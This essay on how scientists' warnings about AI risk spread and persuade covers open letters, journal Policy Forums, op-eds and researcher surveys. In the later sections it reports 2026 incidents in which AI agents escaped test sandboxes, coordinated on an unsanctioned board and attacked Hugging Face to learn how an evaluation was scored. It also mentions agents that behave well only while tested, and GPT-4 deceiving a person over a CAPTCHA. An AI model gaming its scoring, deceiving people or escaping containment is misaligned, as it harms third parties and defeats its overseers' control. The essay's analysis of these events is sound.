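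Trippenbach and colleagues call the extinction statement the most successful attempt so far to draw public and media attention to AI risk. But they see little strong evidence that this or similar warnings increased public interest in regulating AI. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the statement came out. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

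Search data are a weak measure of concern, as the authors admit, because people can worry about something without looking it up. The organisers of the extinction statement also wanted to show experts that their colleagues shared their fears, and they could do that even if public searches did not increase. The data are stronger evidence against trying to build a mass movement with statements about extinction. Experiments on the distraction hypothesis test whether such statements make people care less about present harms.

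### Concern without urgency

Polls suggest that many people are concerned about AI but don't consider it urgent. Trippenbach and colleagues report a Seismic Foundation survey from June 2025 of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Of those surveyed, 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. In several polls since 2023, around 60 per cent of people were also concerned about losing control of AI, with little change over time. But when the Seismic Foundation asked people to rank the world's problems, they put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

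Americans gave similar answers to Reuters and Ipsos in 2025, when 71 per cent were concerned that AI would put too many people permanently out of work and 77 per cent that someone would use it to cause political chaos. The Future of Life Institute's poll that October also found that a majority supported delaying superintelligence. A politician who reads these polls might conclude that rules for AI would be popular but that few people would base their vote on the issue. The polls all predate the break-ins of summer 2026, which may have changed people's priorities.

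### A worked example

A scientist could compare warnings by multiplying the number of people who finish each text by the share who change their minds and the share of that effect that lasts. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented warning | People who finish it | Change their minds | Effect left after a month | Minds changed after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Op-ed | 100,000 | 10% | 50% | 5,000 |
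| Journal opinion article | 10,000 | 10% | 50% | 500 |
| News story about an open letter | 2,000,000 | 1% | 25% | 5,000 |

The op-ed and the news story persuade the same number of people, although the news story has 20 times as many readers. If the news story persuades only one reader in a thousand, the letter's total falls to 500, the same as the journal article's. A scientist who knows only the size of each audience therefore cannot tell which warning persuaded more people.

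The calculation also treats every reader as equally important. The journal article's 500 readers might include an official drafting an AI law, who could matter more than thousands of others. The elites in the op-ed experiment were harder to persuade than the public, but three of the four op-eds clearly shifted their views on the main question.

Real numbers for the middle columns would need an experiment that compares the three kinds of warning directly, which none of the studies above does. Researchers could present one claim about AI as a journal article, a signed statement and an op-ed, randomly assign people to read one of the three or nothing, and question everyone immediately and again a month later. A fifth group could read only a news story about the signed statement.

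## What makes a warning look authoritative

A warning can look authoritative because a respected editor chose it, outside experts checked it, its authors are distinguished, or many people agree with it.

### Editors, referees, names and numbers

Unlike open letters, opinion pieces in journals and newspapers are selected by an editor. The publisher of Science told Policy Forum authors that "opinion is acceptable but other views should be acknowledged", according to *Engaging Policy in Science Writing*. An editor who applies this rule checks that authors treat opposing views fairly, but not that their own views are correct.

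Only journals offer peer review. Policy Forums undergo it "in many cases", according to the same study, so readers can't tell from the label alone whether a particular article was peer reviewed.

All three kinds of publication can use their authors' standing, and an op-ed depends on it most. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, a press release for the longer Science article, emphasizes that standing by introducing Hinton as the world's most-cited computer scientist, Daniel Kahneman as the most-cited economist, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari as one of the most influential public intellectuals. These descriptions may all be accurate, but Kahneman's work on how people misjudge risks gave him no special knowledge of whether an AI system would resist being switched off.

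Scientists' reputations also can't settle a question when distinguished people disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. A journalist could base a story on either man's view and truthfully call him an expert.

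Open letters are best at showing that many people agree, since even a large group of co-authors rarely exceeds a few dozen.

### One article, several labels

Science published the article by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues as a Policy Forum, but Oxford gave it the grander label of "expert consensus paper". The Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024) also used the word "consensus", and the institute's research director praised the article as "scholarship". Both organisations had researchers among the authors, so they had a reason to make the article sound important.

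Oxford's repository, an online catalogue of its staff's publications, lists the article by Bengio and colleagues as a peer-reviewed journal article, and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem puts it in a similar category. RAND, an American research organisation, was more careful. Its page lists Science as the place of publication and adds only a general note that many RAND studies appear in peer-reviewed journals.

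| Who described the article | Label |
|---|---|
| Science | Policy Forum |
| University of Oxford, press release | "Expert consensus paper" |
| Vector Institute | "Major paper", "consensus paper", "scholarship" |
| Oxford's repository | Journal article, peer reviewed |
| Hebrew University's repository | Article, peer-review |
| RAND | External publication, published in Science |

"Consensus paper" is the label most likely to mislead. In medicine, a consensus statement often comes from a panel that reviews the evidence and votes on each recommendation. Here, 25 people who were willing to write together agreed on a text. Stuart Russell called it "a consensus paper by leading experts", which is fair if he meant that those experts agreed with each other, but their agreement doesn't show what other AI researchers thought.

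Even the 25 co-authors had different priorities. In Oxford's press release, the engineer Philip Torr says that the benefits of AI will outweigh the downsides if people are careful, and that one of his biggest immediate worries is an Orwellian state. Harari warns of human extinction. Frank Hutter, who works on automated machine learning, wants more AI research. These views are compatible and fit the same recommendations, but someone who knew only that the group had reached a consensus would not expect such a range.

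The "peer reviewed" label may be correct, since referees read many Policy Forums, or it could be a default that a repository applies to everything in a peer-reviewed journal. Either way, it would be wrong to write that a peer-reviewed study found that people may lose control of AI. The article argues that this could happen and cites research by others, but it does not present original research that found it.

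Repository records can also contain mistakes. Oxford's record gives 9 September 2023 as the date Science accepted the article, about six weeks before the first preprint appeared. That date is almost certainly wrong, because the last preprint cites political agreements from November and December 2023. Someone may have typed the wrong date or entered the date of an earlier step.

The publication dates are easier to reconcile. Oxford gives 20 May 2024, the day of its press release, and the Hebrew University gives 24 May, which is probably the date of the printed issue. But another Oxford page lists "COVID-19" as a keyword for the article by Bengio and colleagues, which is about AI. If nobody noticed that error, the "peer reviewed" entry may not have been checked carefully either.

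Someone who cites the article can safely say that Science published it as a Policy Forum and that 25 named people wrote it, which is already a good reason to read it.

### Signatures have no denominator

The website of *Pacing the Frontier* at one point listed 1,171 signatories who worked at AI companies. As with other letters, outsiders don't know how many people considered signing, so they can't calculate what share did. Dividing by the companies' total staff would not work, because it would count people who never saw the letter, and people who agreed with it but feared for their jobs, as having refused.

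People who choose to take part in something can differ greatly from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University, surveyed before the event began, gave an average probability of 50.5 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2 per cent. The wording differed slightly, and AI had improved a lot in the two years between the surveys, but the main reason for the gap may be that people who worry about AI are more likely to attend an event about it, and they are probably also more likely to sign a letter about it.

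A survey can measure opinion among AI researchers better than an open letter can, because its organisers decide whom to ask and can count those who don't answer. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported the newest result on 7 November: more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, which is close to what the pause letter demanded. Using this result to check the letters requires knowing how many researchers were invited and how many replied, because a majority of respondents represents a majority of researchers only if those who didn't reply would have answered in roughly the same way.

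### What 4,260 researchers worried about

The largest survey with a detailed published method, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), had less alarming results. The researchers collected the names of people who had posted AI papers on a preprint website between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516 in June and July 2024. Of these, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The analysis used 4,260 responses.

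In one open-ended question, researchers asked participants, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 answers into categories. Malicious use came top with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk got 3.4 per cent. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a member of the team presented these results as a corrective to media hype and noted that existential risk was not among the top ten concerns.

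The ranking depends partly on how the researchers drew their categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4 per cent), "advanced AI" (2 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1 per cent) separately from existential risk, though many people who worry about extinction would put all four under one heading. Together the four make up at most about 10 per cent of answers, almost as many as malicious use. This is an upper limit because one answer could go into as many as three categories.

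The question also asked for only one worry, so the 3 per cent figure does not mean that 97 per cent of researchers dismiss extinction. A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction at 5 per cent might still worry more about job losses, which seem nearly certain. The figure does suggest that the extinction statement focused on a subject few researchers would have raised first.

Participants were optimistic overall, with 87 per cent thinking that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks and only 9 per cent that the risks were greater. But a person can expect both large benefits and large dangers. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and two co-authors, in which 41 per cent of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 per cent of the public.

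The answers also predate the 2026 break-ins by two years. The sample was broad, including scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it. It is a good guide to what people who publish about AI think, but perhaps a poorer guide to the views of those who build the most advanced systems.

### The 2023 survey and its critics

Campaigners have more often quoted an older survey, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and received 2,778 replies. The median participant put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or permanently take away humanity's power over its own future, at 5 per cent in most versions of the question and 10 per cent in one.

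Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. He thought many were written from the perspective of people who expect doom, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics also declined for this reason, the results would make researchers look more worried than they are.

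AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, not its risks, and that it paid participants so that people without strong views would also take part. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Participants who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, so the result did not come only from people who were already worried.

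This is a good answer to the charge that activists swamped the survey, but a less complete one to Dietterich, because about 15 per cent of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. AI Impacts points out that these people could see only the first few pages, and that most had probably left before any mention of extinction. It accepts that some researchers stay away because of their opinions, but doubts that many do.

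AI Impacts criticised O'Donovan and colleagues in turn. It put the response rate for their larger survey at 4 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for its own, while they reported 7.6 per cent. Both figures for the larger survey are correct, because 7.6 per cent of the people invited started it and about 4 per cent gave answers that the researchers analysed. The 4 per cent figure is fairer to compare with the rate of analysed replies in another survey.

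Even a low response rate lets readers calculate limits on how widely a view is held. About half of the 2,778 participants in 2023 (roughly 1,400 people) gave a probability of at least 5 per cent. The share of all 20,000 who thought the risk was that high could therefore be anywhere from about 7 per cent, if everyone who did not reply would have given a lower figure, to about 93 per cent, if none of them would have. The true share is presumably well inside that range, and evidence about who tends to reply can narrow it. Nobody can calculate such a range for a letter without knowing how many people its organisers approached.

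A weakness of surveys is that respondents don't choose the question. AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk and asked about it directly. O'Donovan and colleagues think existential risk gets too much attention in the debate, and they asked an open question that left more room for other worries. A letter has the advantage that each signatory has at least publicly accepted its exact words.

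### The same people in different places

By late 2026, someone following the subject could have read Bengio in Science, seen his name on several letters and read his op-eds in Time. Hinton was also a co-author in Science and signed many of the same letters, and newspapers often quoted him. A warning that one scientist repeats in a journal, a letter and a newspaper is still one person's judgment, even though it can feel like confirmation from three sources.

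Independent warnings should raise a reader's estimate of a danger more than repeated ones. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a serious danger at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, and a careful expert is twice as likely to issue a warning if the danger is real as if it is not. One warning doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. Warnings from three independent experts double the odds three times, to 8 to 9, or about 47 per cent. If one expert issues all three warnings and the later ones contain nothing new, the estimate should stay at about 18 per cent.

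A warning from both Bengio and Hinton should count for more than a warning from one of them, but for less than a warning from two strangers who reached the same conclusion separately. Bengio and Hinton work in the same field, know many of the same researchers and have read much of the same evidence, so they could share a mistaken assumption about how AI will develop, and their agreement would not reveal it.

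The overlap extends beyond these two. Russell and Hadfield worked on both Science articles, and Dawn Song, a co-author of the longer one, wrote a comment for *Pacing the Frontier*. The last preprint of the longer article also cites the extinction statement, which Bengio and Hinton had both signed, as part of its evidence that experts were worried.

Repeating a warning can still be useful, because it reaches new readers and shows that the author still believes it. A later warning can also contain new evidence, as Bengio's did after the break-ins of 2026. In that case, readers should give weight to the incidents, which would be just as informative if an unknown author had described them.

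The most useful person to add would be someone with different training, different friends and no earlier commitment to the conclusion. A computer security specialist who investigated one of the break-ins and came away alarmed might add more than another letter with Hinton's name at the top.

### Does asking for a policy cost scientists trust?

Scientists who propose laws may worry that readers will take them for campaigners and stop trusting their research. *Engaging Policy in Science Writing* suggests this as one reason why only 27 per cent of Policy Forums made a specific proposal and named who should carry it out and how. The study found that these articles averaged just over 100 scientific citations, compared with more than 250 for those that proposed nothing. The gap may mean that advocacy harms scientists professionally, or only that other scientists find less in a policy proposal to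 use in their own research.

In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and four colleagues tested how the American public reacts to scientists' advocacy. They showed 1,235 adults a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post about an interview he had given. Each person saw one of six versions of the post, chosen at random. In the mildest, Wilson reported a scientific finding. In three others he described the dangers of climate change, discussed the arguments for and against several policies, or urged people to act without saying how. In the last two he backed a specific policy, either limits on carbon dioxide from coal-fired power stations or more nuclear power stations.

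Participants found Wilson about equally credible in five of the six versions. His credibility fell only when he called for nuclear power stations. Calling for limits on coal did not lower it, so the effect depended on which policy he backed. Trust in climate scientists in general did not differ significantly between the groups.

This suggests that scientists who warn about AI can ask for incident reports or safety cases without automatically losing trust, and that an unpopular or surprising demand may lose them more. But Wilson's readers already knew about climate change, and many had probably heard that most climate scientists agree about its cause, whereas AI researchers publicly disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Wilson also had no company or research institute that stood to gain from his advice, while some people who warn about AI do. One Facebook post also cannot show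 what happens to a scientist who campaigns for years.

A journal can lose trust too. Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020, and Floyd Jiuyun Zhang studied the effects in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). In the summer of 2021, he randomly assigned more than 4,000 Americans to read about either the endorsement or a new visual design for the journal. He then asked how much they trusted Nature and offered them articles about COVID-19 from Nature and other sources.

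Donald Trump's supporters, the people Nature most needed to persuade, trusted the journal much less after they read about its endorsement of Joe Biden, and fewer of them asked for its articles on vaccines. They also trusted scientists in general less. Biden's supporters trusted Nature slightly more, if at all, and the endorsement hardly changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

The closest match to Zhang's case in the AI debate is Nature's unsigned editorial of June 2023 against talk of an AI doomsday, in which the journal itself also took a side. Zhang's result suggests that people who fear extinction may have trusted Nature less afterwards. The result applies less well to a Policy Forum or a Comment, where outside authors give their own opinion. Readers who don't know the difference might still blame the journal, especially if a press release calls the article a consensus paper.

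An endorsement in a presidential election is also far more partisan than most warnings about AI. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the same statement on superintelligence, but they would never have endorsed the same candidate. If AI comes to divide voters by party, scientists who warn about it may face the reaction Zhang measured. His experiment may also overstate how many people react this way in ordinary life, because he told participants about the endorsement, and many Trump supporters would otherwise never have heard of it.

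## How fast each kind of warning can appear

The pause letter and Yudkowsky's op-ed were both online 15 days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The longer Science article by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues came out more than a year later. The comparison depends on the starting date, and measuring from GPT-4's release makes journals look very slow.

### Intervals in 2023 and 2024

| Starting point | Publication | Days between them |
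|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's release, 14 March 2023 | Pause letter, 29 March 2023 | 15 |
| GPT-4's release, 14 March 2023 | Yudkowsky in Time, 29 March 2023 | 15 |
| Pause letter's launch, 29 March 2023 | Hogarth in the Financial Times, 13 April 2023 | 15 |
| First preprint, 24 October 2023 | Bengio, Hinton and colleagues in Science, 20 May 2024 | 209 |

These dates are all public, but none of them is the day on which an author decided to write.

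The Future of Life Institute dated the pause letter 22 March, eight days after GPT-4 came out, so its staff had probably finished the text by then. They may have started much earlier, because Struckman and Kupiec reported that the institute approached people weeks before the letter's launch. That leaves little time for drafting after GPT-4's release. The staff could have begun with a general call for a pause and added the comparison with GPT-4 later.

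Yudkowsky's op-ed criticised the pause letter on the day the letter came out, so he must have seen the letter in advance. He wrote at least part of the op-ed after 14 March, because it includes an email his partner sent on a day she was reading about GPT-4's test results. He and Time's editors finished it within about two weeks of that date.

The 15 days between the pause letter and Hogarth's essay are less informative, because Hogarth had followed the subject for years and could have started his long essay before the letter existed.

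The 209 days for the Science article run from its first public version, not from the start of the work. In the last preprint, Bengio and colleagues mention a "first submission" but don't date it. The impossible acceptance date in Oxford's repository, 9 September 2023, could be the day they submitted the article. If so, publication came 254 days after submission, but this is a guess. Counting from GPT-4's release would give 433 days, which would be unfair to the journal because the authors were not responding to GPT-4 in particular.

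### Responses to the Hugging Face break-in

A fairer test compares responses to a single event. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to a timeline in Fortune (2026), but OpenAI did not disclose its models' role until 21 July. That disclosure is the better starting point, because outsiders could not respond to the models' role before they knew about it.

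| Response | Date | Days after disclosure | Does it refer to the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress | 23 July | 2 | Yes, in the sponsor's press release |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 28 July | 7 | No |
| Bengio in Time | 9 September | 50 | Yes, as one of the summer's incidents |
| Containment letter | 13 October | 84 | Yes, as one of a series of incidents |

The fastest response was a bill, not a warning by scientists. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, reports that Congressman Ted Lieu introduced it two days after the disclosure. His colleague Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of another AI bill the same day. Lieu may also have worked from an existing text, because two days is very little time to write a law.

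*Pacing the Frontier* came out a week after the disclosure, and journalists linked the two. A picture caption in ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reads "AI workers call for slowdown after extensive OpenAI security incident". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives a broader explanation, citing a whole summer of unsettling advances.

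The statement is about AI that automates AI research, which was already worrying the companies, and does not mention the break-in. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that Anthropic had argued in June that the world lacked the tools to pace this research deliberately. The statement makes the same point in very similar words. When Anthropic endorsed the statement, it cited its own June research in a message that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

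Other evidence suggests that the organisers started before 21 July. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg was the first to report that the letter was circulating. A reporter's notes, quoted by thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, record Sam Altman telling journalists that OpenAI took part in the "language" of the petition. Negotiating the wording with a large company and collecting more than 1,100 signatures from competing firms would have been hard in seven days, but not impossible, because the break-in had alarmed many employees and may have led some hesitant ones to sign.

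Wang goes further and alleges a premeditated campaign by effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He traces links between that movement and two non-profits that helped to organise the letter, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. These links are personal or financial and don't show when anyone wrote the text. Early preparation would not be sinister in any case, since people who expect an accident will have little time to draft a statement after it happens.

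The American advocacy group ARI published a letter in which policy leaders called the break-in a "warning shot" and asked the Trump administration to investigate.

Bengio took seven times as long as the organisers of *Pacing the Frontier*, although he wrote alone and had published in Time before. Yudkowsky needed about two weeks at most, so the format cannot explain the delay. Bengio may have been busy, or he may have wanted to learn more before writing.

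In late July, Nolan described how two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its investigation, which Platformer, a technology newsletter, says is 91 pages long. A single model can run as many separate agents at once, and METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored, not stealing answers.

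The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July could not have known this. Bengio could have, and in his blog post that week he asked why AI agents were "coordinating". Anyone who wrote about the attack in July might have had to correct the number of agents and their motive. *Pacing the Frontier* avoided that problem by leaving the incident out.

The containment letter seems the slowest of the four responses, but it probably took less time than the 84-day count suggests. According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, it followed a series of incidents, and some of them became public well after 21 July. The signatories also argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, a month after six companies signed the White House accord on voluntary measures. If the accord prompted that argument, the organisers wrote that part of the letter in the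 last few weeks before publication.

The article by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, which appeared in Science 209 days after its preprint, is a rough guide to how long a journal takes. At that pace, a preprint about the break-in posted on 21 July would reach Science on 15 February 2027. Some journal opinion, such as an unrefereed Nature Comment or a staff editorial, can appear much sooner.

### What a slow article gains

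Authors who wait for a journal get more chances to find mistakes, and readers of a preprint can object before the final version goes to print. Bengio and colleagues used the time to soften some predictions, strengthen their demands and update what they wrote about regulation.

The Science article is also a permanent record. Its digital object identifier is a code that should still lead to the article if the journal reorganises its website, and anyone who cites it in ten years will be citing the same text. The web page of *Pacing the Frontier* is less stable. The number of signatories in its heading has changed several times, and the organisers could also edit the statement or take it down. Other websites have copied the text, but a reader would have to decide which copy to trust.

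A permanent record matters most to people who need to justify a decision later, and probably doesn't matter to newspaper readers. An official who recommends safety cases, for example, can cite a fixed text with named authors and a list of sources.

### What it loses

The technology can change while the authors wait. In the last preprint, Bengio and colleagues estimate that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year. They also write that each year training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient and chips 1.4 times more cost-effective.

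At those rates, in 209 days investment would grow by a factor of about 1.9, algorithmic efficiency by 1.7 and the value for money of chips by 1.2. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 3.8, so the effective computing power behind the best models could almost have quadrupled between the first preprint and the journal article. This calculation is rough, because progress comes in jumps and four times the computing power does not make a model four times as capable. Still, going by the paper's own figures, an article could quickly go out of date.

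The seven-month wait was also long given what some co-authors believed. Jeff Clune, a co-author at the University of British Columbia, said in the University of Oxford's press release that a breakthrough in self-improving AI "could happen any month", which would be a strong reason not to keep a warning private for that long.

Authors can also change jobs before a paper is published. In the acknowledgments of the last preprint, Bengio and colleagues note that Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind after they wrote the manuscript, and that Ashwin Acharya had changed employer since the first submission. Readers of the October version would have had no reason to connect Dragan with Google. By the time the article appeared in Science, she worked for a company that she and her coauthors wanted governments to regulate.

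Delay matters less for general arguments than for specific facts. The reasoning about imperfect reward signals was as relevant in May as it had been in October, and rules that take effect at certain levels of AI ability do not depend on a date. An article about the latest model or accident would have become outdated much faster.

Fast commentary can also go out of date. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the author argues that companies and governments should start coordinating a slowdown early, then admits that he wrote this the day before and that it is "already obsolete" because *Pacing the Frontier* has just come out. A blogger can add a paragraph the next day, and an op-ed writer can publish another piece, as Bengio often has, but journal authors who want to revise a published argument usually have to go through the publication process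 again.

### Publishing twice

A preprint removes much of the delay, because people can read, quote and criticise the paper while the journal is still considering it. If the journal then publishes it, as happened with Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, the authors also gain the standing that comes with being chosen by an editor.

The arrangement also let people without a subscription read nearly the whole argument. The publisher of Science allowed the authors to post their own version for personal use, but treated the journal's version as the definitive one.

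But early publication has disadvantages. Journalists who covered the preprint may see the journal article as old news. Readers may also keep quoting sentences the authors have since changed, such as the October prediction that AI "will" pose unprecedented control challenges. And if referees find a serious mistake, it is already public.

### Aiming for a summit

Bengio and colleagues released a preprint of their article eight days before the first AI Safety Summit, which opened at Bletchley Park in England on 1 November 2023. Science published the article the day before the second summit, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024.

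The University of Oxford built its press release around the Seoul meeting. The release opens with a complaint of insufficient progress since Bletchley Park, and in it co-author Philip Torr calls on governments to move from "vague proposals to concrete commitments". The summit gave reporters a reason to cover an argument that had been public for months.

The editors of Science may have put the article online on the Monday because the summit would have been over by the time the printed issue came out at the end of that week. For an article meant to inform the summit, those four extra days would have done more harm than the previous seven months of delay.

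The press release also let the authors add topical information. The last preprint says only that AI regulators need far more money than almost any current plan would give them. The press release compares the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the $6.7 billion budget of the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines. An article that is slow to be published can therefore come with a topical summary written days before publication.

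An article published one day before a summit can get into news stories about it, but is probably too late to change what governments agree there, because diplomats negotiate most of the text in advance. The preprint of the Science article had been available since October, so officials preparing for Seoul could have used it.

Organisers can also time letters and op-eds to scheduled events. The Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement* the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when financial reporters were already writing about the company. Organisers can plan around the dates of summits and share sales, which suits journal articles that take months. They can't plan around the date of a break-in, so a scientist who wants to respond to one within a week needs a nearly finished text or an editor who can move quickly.

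## Charges of hype and the replies to them

About a day after the pause letter went online, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru complained that it cited her work for a claim she rejects. Since then, critics have accused warnings about extreme AI risk of misusing evidence, exaggerating what AI can do, serving the AI industry and distracting people from present harms. Someone can accept one of these charges without accepting the rest.

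Many AI researchers dislike hype. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, hype was the biggest worry about AI in 5.1 per cent of answers, and existential risk in 3.4 per cent, according to the full table published by RAI UK. The hype category covers exaggerated promises as well as exaggerated dangers.

### Misuse of evidence

The pause letter opens with the claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". It cites in support "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the dangers of large language models. Gebru replied, as NDTV reported, that the letter's writers "basically say the opposite of what we say", because the paper warns against inflated claims about AI. Bender added that the risks had always been about powerful people, oppression and damage to the information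 that everyone relies on, rather than AI being too powerful.

The four authors issued a joint statement on 31 March, two days after the launch. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these ideas, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Both sides thought AI was dangerous, but *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, blames the harms on the people and corporations that deploy automated systems.

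Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut also objected to the use of her work. She had co-written a paper arguing that present-day AI could affect decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats. She said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that AI did not need to reach human-level intelligence to make those threats worse.

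Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied that citing someone means only that the person cited endorses the sentence in question, not the whole letter. This rule is reasonable, but the citation of "Stochastic Parrots" doesn't meet it, because the sentence links the profound risks AI can pose, which Gebru and her co-authors accept, to "human-competitive intelligence", which they consider hype. The citation would have been much easier to defend without those two words.

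The letter cites 12 pieces of research, and Reuters found four experts who were unhappy about it. Dan Hendrycks, whose work the letter also cites, stood by its contents. The letter handles at least one other source well. The passage reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) quotes OpenAI's view that independent review might be important "at some point", then adds that the point is now, so readers can tell OpenAI's words from the letter's own judgement.

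A journal might have caught the mistake. Editors often choose referees from the people an article cites, and anyone who knew "Stochastic Parrots" would probably have objected. But not every Policy Forum goes to referees, and few referees read every source. A journal article's co-authors at least share responsibility for its references, whereas the people who signed the pause letter had not chosen the letter's references. One signatory, the psychologist Gary Marcus, still spent much of the day after the launch arguing with critics on Twitter.

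Publicity exposed the problem within two days, while a misleading citation in a little-read journal can go unnoticed for years. But more than 1,800 people had signed the letter before the problem was exposed, and a referee would have raised the objection before publication.

### Exaggeration

Yann LeCun has "zero concerns" about the break-ins of 2026 and considers such incidents totally preventable. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments that companies use for testing. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Berkeley, also blamed bad engineering in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an interview with the French newspaper Libération. He said that OpenAI had let its agents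 do whatever they wanted, and that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get.

LeCun and Jordan are probably right about the engineering, and the scientists who signed the containment letter also wanted better test environments. But a poorly secured test environment explains only how the agents got out, and not why they attacked anyone. According to METR, those that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. LeCun's description is accurate only if "what they've been asked to do" means getting a high score. That would be the problem Bengio and colleagues had described in Science, in which a system raises its score in ways its developers did not intend.

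Jordan's comparison with chemical engineering is also less reassuring than it sounds. Governments regulate chemical plants strictly because bad engineering can kill the neighbours.

The disagreement about future systems is harder to resolve. LeCun thinks competent engineers can contain AI agents. Cohen and colleagues argued in Science that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise that it was being tested and behave well until someone released it. The break-ins don't show who is right, because the sandboxes were poor. An escape from a well-built sandbox would be much stronger evidence against LeCun's view.

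In April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face attack, Nature published a feature on warnings of AI doom. *AI末日论* ("AI doomsday theory"; Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, drew on it. Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, saw no especially credible way for AI to cause human extinction. Mok, a technology policy researcher at Duke University, argued that success in controlled areas such as programming did not mean AI could handle complicated real-world problems. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, said AI has no concept of what is real.

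OpenAI's agents broke into Luccioni's company less than three months later. The break-in supports a point Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes in the same article, that a system's abilities matter more than whether it truly understands the world. It also weakens Mok's argument, because the agents attacked a working company's systems outside their test. It does not refute Luccioni, since an agent may be able to break into a computer without any concept of reality.

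Zhang also describes a well-known case in which GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight so that a person would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Researchers had prompted the model towards the deception, so critics were right to object when people presented it as the model's own idea. The 2026 incidents are harder to dismiss because, as *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* reported, models got out of their test environments and compromised outside systems.

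Sceptics can exaggerate too. Three per cent of about 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, but Zhang writes that only 3 per cent worry about it.

The incidents fall far short of showing that today's AI could wipe out humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that this year's International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do that, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The agents of summer 2026 had reached real-world systems. In 2023, a scientist's correct prediction that AI agents would attack an outside company to find out how a test was scored would have sounded alarmist.

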